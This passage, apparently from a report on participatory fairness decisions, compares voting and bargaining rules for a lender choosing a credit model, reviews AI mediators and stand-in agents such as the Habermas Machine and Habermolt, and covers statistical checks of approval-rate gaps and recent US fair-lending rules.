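The rules are easier to compare on a single decision. Suppose the lender, a smaller group of applicants and a larger group each score four candidate models. Higher scores are better, and each party has one vote.

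| Model | Lender | Smaller group | Larger group | Borda points | Total | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 40 | 2 | 720 |
| B | 14 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 36 | 10 | 1,680 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 320 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 33 | 11 | 1,331 |

Model A wins a majority vote because the lender and the larger group both rank it first. It also wins the Borda count, with three points from each of its supporters and none from the smaller group. The utilitarian rule, which selects the option with the highest total utility, also picks A.

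The worst-off rule, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, chooses the model whose lowest score is highest. It selects D, where nobody gets less than 11.

The Nash bargaining rule subtracts each party's fallback from its score, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the largest product. If every fallback is zero, the product is the three scores multiplied together, and B wins. Because the scores are multiplied, the result depends on their proportional changes. Moving from B to A would raise the lender's score by 43% and the larger group's by 80% but cut the smaller group's by 83%, so the product would fall to 1.43 × 1.80 × 0.17, or about 43% of its value under B.

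John Nash derived the product rule from four conditions that he thought any reasonable settlement should meet. No available alternative should be better for everyone. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. Changing the units in which someone measures their gains should not affect the outcome. Removing an option that wouldn't have won should not change the winner. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) explain in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* that the product rule is the only one that satisfies all four conditions.

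Nash's proof doesn't quite cover a choice among four models because, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, it requires a convex set of outcomes, in which any mixture of two available outcomes is also available. The lender could create mixtures by assigning applicants to models at random. Using A for a quarter of them and B for the rest would give average scores of 15.5, 9.5 and 12, and their product, 1,767, is higher than B's alone. An even split between A and C would give 12, 11 and 11, which is at least as good as D for everyone and better for the lender. If the parties reject lotteries, they can still multiply the scores, but without Nash's guarantee that no other rule meets his conditions.

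### What a point is worth

Adding scores requires assuming that a point means the same to each party. Suppose the smaller group had used a scale three times as long, so that its scores were 6, 36, 60 and 33. Its preferences would be the same, but the totals would be 44, 60, 68 and 55, and C would win. The Nash choice would still be B. The smaller group's scores would triple, as would its fallback score if it had one, so every product of gains would triple and their order would stay the same.

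The worst-off rule also relies on comparing scores between people. It selects D over B because the lowest score under D is 11, while the larger group scores only 10 under B. Choosing D raises the lowest score by one point but lowers the lender's score by three and the smaller group's by one. If the smaller group had used a scale half as long, its scores for B and D would be 6 and 5.5, and the rule would select B. A lender that wants to help whoever is worst off therefore needs a measure that means the same for everyone, such as the share of good borrowers it refuses.

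Majority voting and Borda avoid this problem because they do not measure how strongly people feel. Under Borda, when the smaller group ranks A last, A loses the same three points whether the group finds it slightly worse than D or ruinous.

Problems of scale also affect fairness methods that involve no voting. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat groups of people who share one prediction model as parties to a bargain. The fallback is a crude model that predicts the same value for everyone. Each group's ideal is the model that would predict best for that group alone. The researchers measure how far a shared model moves each group from its fallback towards its ideal:

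relative improvement = (error of the crude model − error of the shared model) / (error of the crude model − error of the group's ideal model)

One test compared two ways of choosing a model to predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Compared with a crude model, better predictions could reduce error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. A common method, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's ideal, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions became worse than the crude model's. Choosing the model that made the smaller of the two groups' percentage improvements as large as possible gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

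This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) presents it as a well-studied alternative to Nash's rule, in a field where no single solution is correct. In the four-model example with fallbacks of zero, B wins narrowly because its lowest share of any party's ideal is 10/18, or 55.6%, compared with 55% for D.

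The rule gives up Nash's condition that removing a losing option should not change the winner. If every fallback is 4 and each party's ideal is its favourite of the four models, D wins with a lowest share of 43.8%, compared with 42.9% for B. The smaller group would refuse A, which gives it only 2, but removing A lowers the other two parties' ideals, and B then wins with 50%. The parties should therefore decide, before calculating anything, whether unacceptable models count towards the ideals.

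Han and colleagues' method guarantees that no group's predictions are worse than those of a crude statistical model, which it treats as the fallback if bargaining fails. In practice, applicants who reject a lender's model would face whatever the lender does next, rather than the crude model.

### What fallbacks do to power

Under a bargaining rule, a party can refuse any model that leaves it worse off than its fallback would. The table shows how this changes the Nash choice in the example.

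| Fallbacks (lender, smaller group, larger group) | Models that leave nobody below their fallback | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | A, B, C, D | B |
| 4, 4, 4 | B, C, D | B |
| 12, 4, 4 | B | B |
| 12, 0, 0 | A, B | A |
| 4, 4, 9 | B, D | D |

A fallback of 4 lets the smaller group block A, which three of the five rules selected when fallbacks didn't matter. If the lender also has a fallback of 12, it can block C and D, leaving only B. If the lender has that fallback but the applicants have none, A wins, because the lender gains 8 points from A and only 2 from B, and the applicants can't refuse A. In the last row, the larger group has a better alternative, perhaps a rival lender, and gets a model it prefers.

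A bargaining rule that accounts for what each side could get by walking away is useful to a mediator, since an agreement will last only if each side gets at least that much. But a regulator who wants a fair result has no obvious reason to give loan applicants less because they have nowhere else to borrow. Robertson and Salehi doubted whether combining preferences is appropriate when power is unequal, and this rule makes that inequality part of the calculation.

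The fallback also depends on who has authority to act. If the lender can deploy A whenever talks fail, the fallbacks are A's own scores of 20, 2 and 18. Every other model then leaves the lender worse off, so there is nothing to negotiate. If the lender has promised to keep its loan officers until the parties agree, each party's fallback is what it gets from the loan officers' decisions. A regulator can change the outcome by altering that promise, without changing the formula or choosing a model.

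### Protecting a minority

Majority voting protects the smaller group only when another party happens to share its views. One remedy is to give the group's votes more weight. If its Borda points count double, A has 6 points, B has 7, C has 6 and D has 5, so B wins. If its points count more than triple, C wins, although both other parties rank C last. The parties could also let each group veto models that fall below a stated minimum, which would let the smaller group block A but not choose C.

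When a group has many decisions to make, it can give minorities a proportional share of the results. One way to do this is the Method of Equal Shares, which divides a budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose the lender sets aside £100,000 for improvements chosen by 100 applicants, so each applicant has £1,000 of imaginary money. If 20 applicants want a £20,000 interpreting service, they can fund it together, even if the other 80 would have spent the whole budget on a faster app.

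*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) adapted this method for a committee of 38 residents in Winterthur, Switzerland, who had CHF 380,000 to give to cultural projects. The committee first agreed on eight aims, such as supporting newcomers and making local history visible, and voted on how much each should count. Half the money was then allocated by individual votes and half by points that small groups awarded after discussing how well projects served each aim. Members chose this split themselves, and their proposals for the groups' share ranged from 20% to 80% but averaged almost exactly half.

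The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals. Funding the projects with the most points would have paid for 35 using only individual votes, or 33 using only group points. The proportional rule probably explains much of the difference, because it accounts for cost and the voters mostly didn't. But each alternative also used only half the votes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Afterwards, members received "voting receipts" showing which projects their imaginary money had paid for. Thirty of the 32 who answered a survey were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part, though one thought individual voices had been "somewhat lost". Yang helped design the process, and Scheurer works for the foundation that funds it.

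A lender can't divide a credit model among its applicants in proportion to their numbers, because the model it deploys applies to all of them. It could still use proportional voting for decisions that divide more easily, such as which complaints to investigate first or which new data sources to test.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must work for any rankings people might submit. The group ranking must be consistent, so that if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking must also put X above Y. The group's order for any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, no single person may dictate the result.

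The Borda count fails the condition about pairs. Suppose the lender's developers add two models that are almost the same as B but slightly worse for everyone. With six models, first place is worth five points. A gets 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 and B gets 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so B now wins, even though two of the three parties still prefer A to B and nobody has changed their mind. A developer who chooses which models go on the ballot can therefore influence a Borda vote by adding models that have no chance of winning.

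Comparing models two at a time by majority vote avoids that problem but can produce a cycle. Suppose applicants rank three models X, Y, Z, loan officers rank them Y, Z, X, and a regulator ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever model they choose, a majority prefers another.

A particular vote can still work despite the theorem. In the four-model example, majorities prefer A to B, B to D and D to C, without a cycle. Some rules can also be better than others. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) takes the theorem as a reason to ask which properties each rule preserves, instead of looking for one best rule. A group worried about how developers choose the options might avoid Borda, while a group that fears deadlock might accept it.

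The theorem also doesn't cover the utilitarian, worst-off and Nash rules, because they use scores as well as rankings. With scores, the parties have to find a way to compare their scales and decide whether to trust each other's numbers.

Arrow's theorem is separate from the impossibility theorems about fairness metrics, which limit what a model can do when groups have different base rates, even if everyone agrees on what fairness requires. Arrow's theorem concerns disagreement between people, and would still hold if developers could build any model they liked.

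### Strategic answers

People who know the rule may misreport their preferences to get a better result. In each row below, one party in the example changes its answers while the others answer honestly.

| Rule | Who misreports | False answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Smaller group | Ranks B above its real favourite, C | B ties with A at 6 points |
| Highest total | Smaller group | Scores B at 17 instead of 12 | B beats A by 41 to 40 |
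| Worst-off | Lender | Scores D at 9 instead of 11 | B replaces D, and the lender gets 14 instead of 11 |
| Nash, with fallbacks of 4 | Larger group | Claims a fallback of 9 | D replaces B, and the group gets 11 instead of 10 |

The smaller group's lies are hard to condemn, since honesty would leave it with A. But others can lie in response. If the lender expects the false Borda ranking, it can rank B last, and A wins again. Lying can also backfire. If the larger group falsely claims that its fallback is 12, no model is acceptable to everyone, and all three parties end up with 4.

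Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences under any voting rule that uses rankings to choose one winner without chance, allows at least three options to win, and doesn't let one voter control the result.

Lee and colleagues thought manipulation was very unlikely at 412 Food Rescue, because each person's model votes on many unpredictable donations. That unpredictability makes it hard to win one particular delivery, but it offers less protection against a general bias, since an employee of a large food pantry could favour large organisations every time. The researchers acknowledged that their view needs to be tested in practice. The argument doesn't help a lender choosing one model from a short list, because everyone can see how their answers will affect the choice. Vineis and colleagues assume that the parties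 state their preferences honestly and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

In Winterthur, committee members adapted to the rule. One stopped giving individual votes to personal favourites, another ignored projects with no chance, and a third dropped projects that already had strong group support. Yang and Scheurer also found that projects with more group support than their earlier online ratings predicted were less likely to get individual votes. This need not have been dishonest, since members had only 20 points each and wanted to use them where they could affect the result. But it made the votes a poor record of what members liked most.

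The lender can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by relying less on the scores people give themselves. It can calculate an applicant group's score from the number of good borrowers who would get loans, and have an independent accountant check its own profit and fallback figures. This works only for measurable interests. An applicant who objects to automated lending on principle, for example, can't prove how strongly she objects.

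### Who chooses the rule

Since different rules select different models, a party that can choose the rule after seeing the scores can often choose the winner. In the example, the lender would suggest a majority vote. The parties should therefore agree on the rule, the voting weights and how to treat fallbacks before anyone scores a model.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want people to decide these questions democratically too, for example through a council that deliberates with expert advice. They argue that stakeholders should have a collective say at every stage of development, including whether to build a system, which data to use and what to optimise, and that the right weights may differ between stages. For the lender, applicants might have most of the votes on what counts as a wrongful refusal, and security staff might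 have most of the votes on how to detect fraud. The framework is theoretical, and they haven't tried it with real stakeholders. Someone would also have to appoint the council, which raises the same problem again.

A group that can't agree on a rule can calculate the result under several rules. In the four-model example, B comes first or second under every rule and every set of fallbacks considered here, as long as the majority vote compares models in pairs. The parties might accept B for that reason, even if they still disagree about why it is the right choice.

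## Using AI systems as mediators or stand-ins

Discussion takes hours, and a vote records what people want but not why. Researchers have tried to ease both problems with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. A model can interview people and show them one another's reasons, or draft statements that a group might accept. It can also stand in for people who are absent, which is a bigger step because it can be done without consulting them.

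### Showing people one another's reasons

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate even when it disappoints them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing other people's experiences increases this willingness.

In a randomized experiment with 181 American online workers, about half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI interviewer about their lives and three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage and the use of race and gender in hiring. Everyone later voted on the three proposals. About half of all participants, some interviewed and some not, also saw a chart of the people who had given interviews. A language model had used each transcript to predict how strongly that person supported the proposal. These participants had to open three profiles,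 from people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to recordings of them. At the end, the software showed every participant a decision that went against their own vote.

The table gives the chart's effects, in standard deviations, on people who hadn't been through the interview. An effect of 0.71 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to roughly its 76th percentile.

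| Outcome | Effect of the chart | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling they had learned about the topic | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Measured change in support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

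The results for abiding by the decision and feeling heard fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also saw the others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but weren't reliably more curious about them or more willing to talk to them.

The interview by itself made people feel more heard, by 0.51. But it weakened the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. A lender that interviewed every applicant before showing them the chart might gain much less trust than the table implies.

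The experiment also shows how an organisation could misuse the method. The chart raised trust even though no real vote decided the outcome and the researchers had selected the profiles so that the crowd seemed to disagree with each participant. A lender could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had made alone. In follow-up interviews, participants asked who had voted which way and why a proposal had failed, and one objected that majority support isn't a reason. The lender should publish real tallies and its reasons alongside the recordings.

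### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which works like a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes wording for the whole group. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

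1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-copies of a statement don't split the vote.
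5. People rate and rank the leading drafts, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements using the criticisms, and people rank those too.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. They add that designers can give minorities more influence by changing the voting rule.

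The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and received training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator.

In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement also rose when a human mediator had written the winning statement, but not when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so private mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

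The findings on minorities are mixed. People in the minority made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, which was more than their share of the group. But participants' own opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

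Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and agreement rose again. They found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions, while views on Brexit didn't change. The 2026 paper, by largely the same team, discusses these results but doesn't add a new trial.

### Objections to drafting for agreement

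Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe (2025) argues that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the system's goal, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of an unresolved disagreement.

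Private mediation also leaves out personal contact. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who never meet miss the chance to build those relationships.

An AI mediator may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate. The study didn't test what the AI would have produced. If a lender used an AI mediator to consult applicants about automating its decisions, those who most object might refuse to take part, and the remaining group would be more favourable to automation than applicants as a whole.

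### Selecting opinions instead of rewriting them

A facilitator can pass on a few of the opinions people wrote instead of merging everyone's views. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared rules for choosing these opinions and warned that rules that select for consensus can leave out minority views.

Suppose 100 loan applicants vote on a long list of opinions, and the lender's board will read only five of them. Eighty of the applicants approve of the same five statements, which all ask for faster decisions in different words. The other 20 approve only of the statement that rent payments should count. If the lender picks the five most popular opinions, all five will ask for faster decisions, and the board won't see the statement about rent.

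A condition called justified representation prevents this. With n people and k places on the final list, if at least n/k people all approve of the same opinion, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. Here n/k is 100/5 = 20, so the rent statement gets a place. If only 19 people had supported it, the condition would not have protected them.

One or two very popular opinions can sometimes satisfy the condition, which leaves the other places unprotected. Under a stricter version, the organiser must be able to divide the participants about evenly among the chosen opinions, with no large group left out. Hafid and colleagues added a test for near-duplicates, which would make the board's list less likely to repeat the request for speed. On data from Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, no rule was best by every measure, but theirs gave the best balance of proportional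 representation and diversity for lists of up to about five opinions.

These rules preserve people's own words but may still rely on predictions of their votes. Each Remesh participant votes on only a few opinions, and the platform predicts their votes on the rest.

### Agents that negotiate with each other

In a fully simulated negotiation, language models play all the parties. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five language-model agents, each with its own instructions, negotiate what a piece of software should do. Each argues for one of five concerns: safety, efficiency, energy saving, security and privacy, and ethical and legal responsibility. They propose requirements, criticise one another's proposals and revise their own for up to three rounds.

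ArgRE then maps which arguments in the exchange attack each other. It accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat all of its attackers. In one example, the agents disagree about how long a self-driving car may take to combine and check its sensor data.

| Argument | Agent | Attacked by | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow 500 milliseconds | Safety | 2, 3 | Yes |
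| 2. That is too slow, and the limit must be 30 | Efficiency | 3, 6 | No |
| 3. Use a fast check within 30, and a slow one for anomalies | Safety | 4, 5 | No |
| 4. The slow check must run separately, with a fallback | Efficiency | 5 | No |
| 5. Use a fast check, a separate slow check and a fallback | Safety | None | Yes |
| 6. Accept that design | Efficiency | None | Yes |

Nothing attacks arguments 5 and 6, so ArgRE accepts them, and they defeat 2, 3 and 4. That leaves no undefeated argument attacking argument 1, so the rule also reinstates the 500-millisecond demand that the safety agent had dropped. A later step merges it into argument 5 and keeps it as a record of where the design came from. The map makes it possible to check how a requirement survived, but a person still has to read it to do so.

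Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five software projects, including a cash machine and a library system. Three people rated how well the output justified 21 requirements. ArgRE averaged 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without the argument map. The raters saw the map and its explanations when rating ArgRE but only a list of requirements when rating the other version, so a higher score for ArgRE was to be expected. ArgRE could trace the full history of only 40.9% of the requirements it accepted. Cheng and colleagues say they didn't test whether the simulated disputes resembled real ones between stakeholders.

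In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to get better at reaching agreements. Two copies of it received opposing roles, such as minimising cost and maximising quality, and discussed one of 1,100 invented dilemmas for up to seven turns. A second model judged whether they had agreed and scored the solution, giving zero if they hadn't.

During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and their average length fell from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. In the main comparison, another AI judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's 63% of the time. No people evaluated the results, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

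The zero score is a problem when such a model is used as a stand-in, because an agent that rejected every version of a model, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, would learn in this training to accept one.

### How accurate are the stand-ins?

ArgRE's agents represent goals, so they can't get a particular person's views wrong, but other systems do make predictions about individuals. In the experiment on losers' consent, the model's predictions matched interviewees' previously stated views 82% of the time on average. How informative that figure is depends on how much people disagree with each other.

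Suppose 80 of 100 applicants prefer the Equal chances model and 20 prefer Single cut-off. A program correctly predicts the choices of 76 people in the larger group but only six in the smaller one. It is 82% accurate, two percentage points better than assuming that everyone prefers Equal chances. It is wrong about 14 of the 20 people who prefer Single cut-off, and it predicts ten supporters of that model instead of 20. A lender should therefore ask for the accuracy within each group, and compare the program's predictions with always guessing the most common answer.

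*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions by itself, where it writes an opinion for the user and ranks possible group statements. At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where 1 means practically identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The model may have been supplying its own view where it knew too little about the user. This evidence is indirect, since people can genuinely agree and only 33 of the opinions came from topic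 interviews. Still, it suggests that the lender should interview people about loans before letting an agent speak for them on that topic.

Language models can also under-represent minority voices when they summarise deliberations, as Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in work cited by Hafid and colleagues.

Under a looser standard of accuracy, which Low and colleagues describe from work by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), a stand-in is accurate if it leads the group to the same result as the real person would have. This suits an organiser who cares only about the result. But if the real vote would be 80 to 20, the stand-ins could misrepresent all 20 dissenters and still meet this standard, because the same side would win.

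### Can simulation replace participation?

The best argument for simulation is that many people will otherwise have no say. The people who ate the food that 412 Food Rescue delivered had no vote on its algorithm, and people who expect a refusal never apply to the lender. Simulating these people, even imperfectly, might at least bring their concerns into the discussion. Newer models may also predict people's views better than the ones used in these experiments, such as Chinchilla, the 2022 model used in the Habermas Machine.

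Better predictions wouldn't mean that people had consented to what an agent says for them, though. Habermolt's users choose to have an agent, but they may not know about most of the discussions it joins. They can correct anything it writes, and the site emails them every week about something to review. Yet of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. An agent that plays "a refused applicant" from a written description doesn't represent a specific person who could correct it.

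Simulation is weakest on legitimacy. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a decision while making it look as if many people had taken part, and that those people might never notice. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that aligning AI with people's values requires institutions through which affected communities can contest decisions. A simulated applicant can produce an objection, but it can't appeal, complain to a regulator or, as Amsterdam's council did, refuse to cooperate. The people Fulay and colleagues interviewed were comfortable with AI collecting and summarising views but didn't want it to make the final decision.

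Deliberation is also meant to give people a chance to change their minds, which they can miss when a stand-in deliberates for them. Users of the Habermas Machine said their view had moved closer to the group's in about 30% of rounds. An agent can change its position while the absent user learns nothing, so the user may not recognise the result as theirs.

Simulation is more defensible as preparation. Before a meeting, the lender could have agents argue about its candidate models and collect their objections. Real applicants could then remove the objections they don't share and add the ones the agents missed. The lender shouldn't count the agents' opinions as votes.

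### Trying these systems on a fairness decision

In the studies described here, nobody used any of these systems to make a fairness decision about a deployed model.

| System | What researchers tested it on | Whose views it used |
|---|---|---|
| AI interviews and chart | Three workplace policies, with simulated decisions | 181 online workers |
| Habermas Machine | British political and social questions | 5,734 UK residents |
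| Rules for selecting opinions | Past discussions on Remesh | People who had taken part in them |
| Habermolt | 140 online deliberations | Users, through 159 agents |
| ArgRE | Requirements for five software projects | None |
| Negotiation training | Invented dilemmas | None |

The proposal to use race and gender in hiring comes closest, but it concerned an employer's policy, not a model. In a fairness decision, unlike most political questions, a popular statement may be mathematically impossible to carry out. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so it could draft a statement that everyone endorses but that requires the lender to meet incompatible fairness metrics, such as equal error rates and equally reliable approvals in groups A and B.

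A lender trying an AI mediator could have its developers check every draft against the candidate models before anyone ranks it. Each draft would need to specify a metric, a threshold and what takes priority in a conflict. Being this specific may reduce support for the drafts. When Low and colleagues compared ways of writing group statements, a prompt that asked for specifics produced the most practical ones. One AI judge predicted that the agents would mostly prefer a vaguer statement, while another predicted that they would mostly prefer the specific one. Because the judges disagreed, the lender would have to ask the applicants which they prefer.

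## Putting an agreement into the model and reopening it

Once a group has agreed on a metric, a threshold and an order of priority, developers can start building. Suppose the lender and its applicants settle on a hybrid rule like those the EARN teams chose:

1. Among applicants with clean credit histories, the approval rates of any two subgroups differ by at most five percentage points. The subgroups are women and men, each split into under-25s and everyone else.
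2. Anyone the lender refuses can complain. If the lender would have approved the same file from a member of another subgroup, it approves the loan.

### Three ways to build the rule

Developers can build the first part into training. They look for the model with the smallest average error that keeps every gap within the limit, usually by adding a penalty:

average error + λ × max(0, largest gap − 0.05)

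The penalty is zero when the largest gap is five points or less. If the gap exceeds five points, developers raise λ until it shrinks. Approval rates jump as each applicant crosses the cut-off, and training software handles such jumps badly, so the software usually works with predicted probabilities instead. Developers therefore have to measure the gap again on the model's actual decisions.

A model trained this way can score applicants without data on their sex or age. Suppose the original model gave 30 points for five years in the same job, which few people under 25 can have. The penalty might cut that to 12 points. More young applicants would get loans, but the lender would lose some information about who will repay.

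The lender could instead keep the original model and set separate cut-offs. If a cut-off of 600 approves 48% of young women and 60% of older men, lowering it to 585 for young women might raise their approval rate to 55% and narrow the gap to five percentage points. This is quick to do and easy to reverse, but the lender has to use sex and age in every decision.

The second part of the rule is a review procedure, and its effect depends on how the developers built the first part. With separate cut-offs, successful complaints can reopen the gap, as in the earlier example with foreign workers. If the model doesn't use sex or age, no complaint can succeed, because changing those entries never changes the score.

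A comparison of real files would be more useful. A loan officer who wasn't involved in the refusal could look at the ten approved applicants most similar to the person complaining, read any new evidence, and either explain the difference in writing or approve the loan. The lender should include reversed decisions when it recalculates the gap. The agreement also has to specify which part takes priority if reversals push the gap above five points.

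### When no model satisfies the rule

A lender can always meet a gap limit by approving everyone or refusing everyone. So when developers report that no model works, they mean none meets the limit along with some other condition, such as a minimum profit. They should name that condition and say whether they have proved the combination impossible or just haven't found a model. Even a month of failed training runs can't prove impossibility, but simple counting sometimes can, as when the lender had to make 500 loans in a group with only 200 good borrowers.

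Suppose the finance director still wants a profit of £285,000, and the search produces two near misses.

| Model | Profit | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Closest model that meets the profit floor | £286,000 | 8 points |
| Most profitable model that meets the gap limit | £277,000 | 5 points |

The parties can now see that the last three points cost £9,000. They could pay for better data, offer smaller first loans, relax one of the conditions or keep the loan officers. The developers shouldn't make this choice for them by quietly treating eight points as close enough. It also helps if the parties agree, before anyone knows whose condition will fail, on the order in which to try these options.

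### A limit nobody can check

Even when a model seems to satisfy the rule, the lender may be unable to show that it does. Suppose 20 young women and 20 older men with clean histories apply, and about half of each subgroup gets a loan. The standard error measures how far an observed gap typically strays from the true one by chance. With an approval rate of p and n people in each subgroup, it is:

√(p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16

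That is 16 points, so this sample can't be used to check a five-point limit. If the true approval rates were both exactly 50%, the observed gap would exceed five points about 64% of the time. If the true rates were 40% and 60%, the model would pass about one time in six.

| People in each subgroup | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 points | ±31 points |
| 80 | 8 points | ±15 points |
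| 200 | 5 points | ±10 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | ±5 points |
| 3,200 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

A lender with 800 people in each subgroup can barely rule out a true gap of more than five points, even if it observes no gap. If the true gap is three points, the lender needs about 3,400 people in each subgroup to have even a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the gap is below five points.

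These calculations matter only if the limit is a promise about how the model will treat future applicants. If the lender promises that last year's approval rates differed by no more than five points, it can check by counting that year's decisions. The parties should say which promise they mean, because chance alone can put a small subgroup's approval rate more than five points from another group's in a single year.

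Equal opportunity is harder to verify than equal approval rates, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The lender can partly solve this problem by combining several years of applications, testing larger groups statistically, and having someone read every refusal in the smallest subgroups. It can also give the model pairs of invented applications that differ in one entry. This test has no sampling error, but it shows only the effect of that entry. The agreement should allow three results: within the limit, over the limit, and too early to tell.

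### What American law allows

An agreement among stakeholders can't override the law. Curto and Comim say their process may lead people to question a law and press for changes, but it shouldn't be used to justify ignoring the law. The lender should have a lawyer mark the illegal options before the meeting. Identifying them has become harder in the United States because the rules are changing.

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes disparate treatment as intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact as a neutral practice harming one group more than others. Under employment law, disparate impact can be illegal even if nobody intended it.

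Separate cut-offs by race or sex are the riskiest way to carry out an agreement, because they are disparate treatment even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bans them in hiring tests. For loans, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's federal rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), bars a statistically sound scoring system from using any protected characteristic except age, which must not count against elderly applicants. The young women's lower cut-off depends on sex, so it would be unlawful.

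The same rule removed disparate impact from the CFPB's reading of the credit law. Since 21 July 2026, a neutral criterion has broken the regulation only if a lender uses it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. A developer who chose features specifically to raise women's approval rate could therefore also be at risk. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

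This may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued in October 2026 to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

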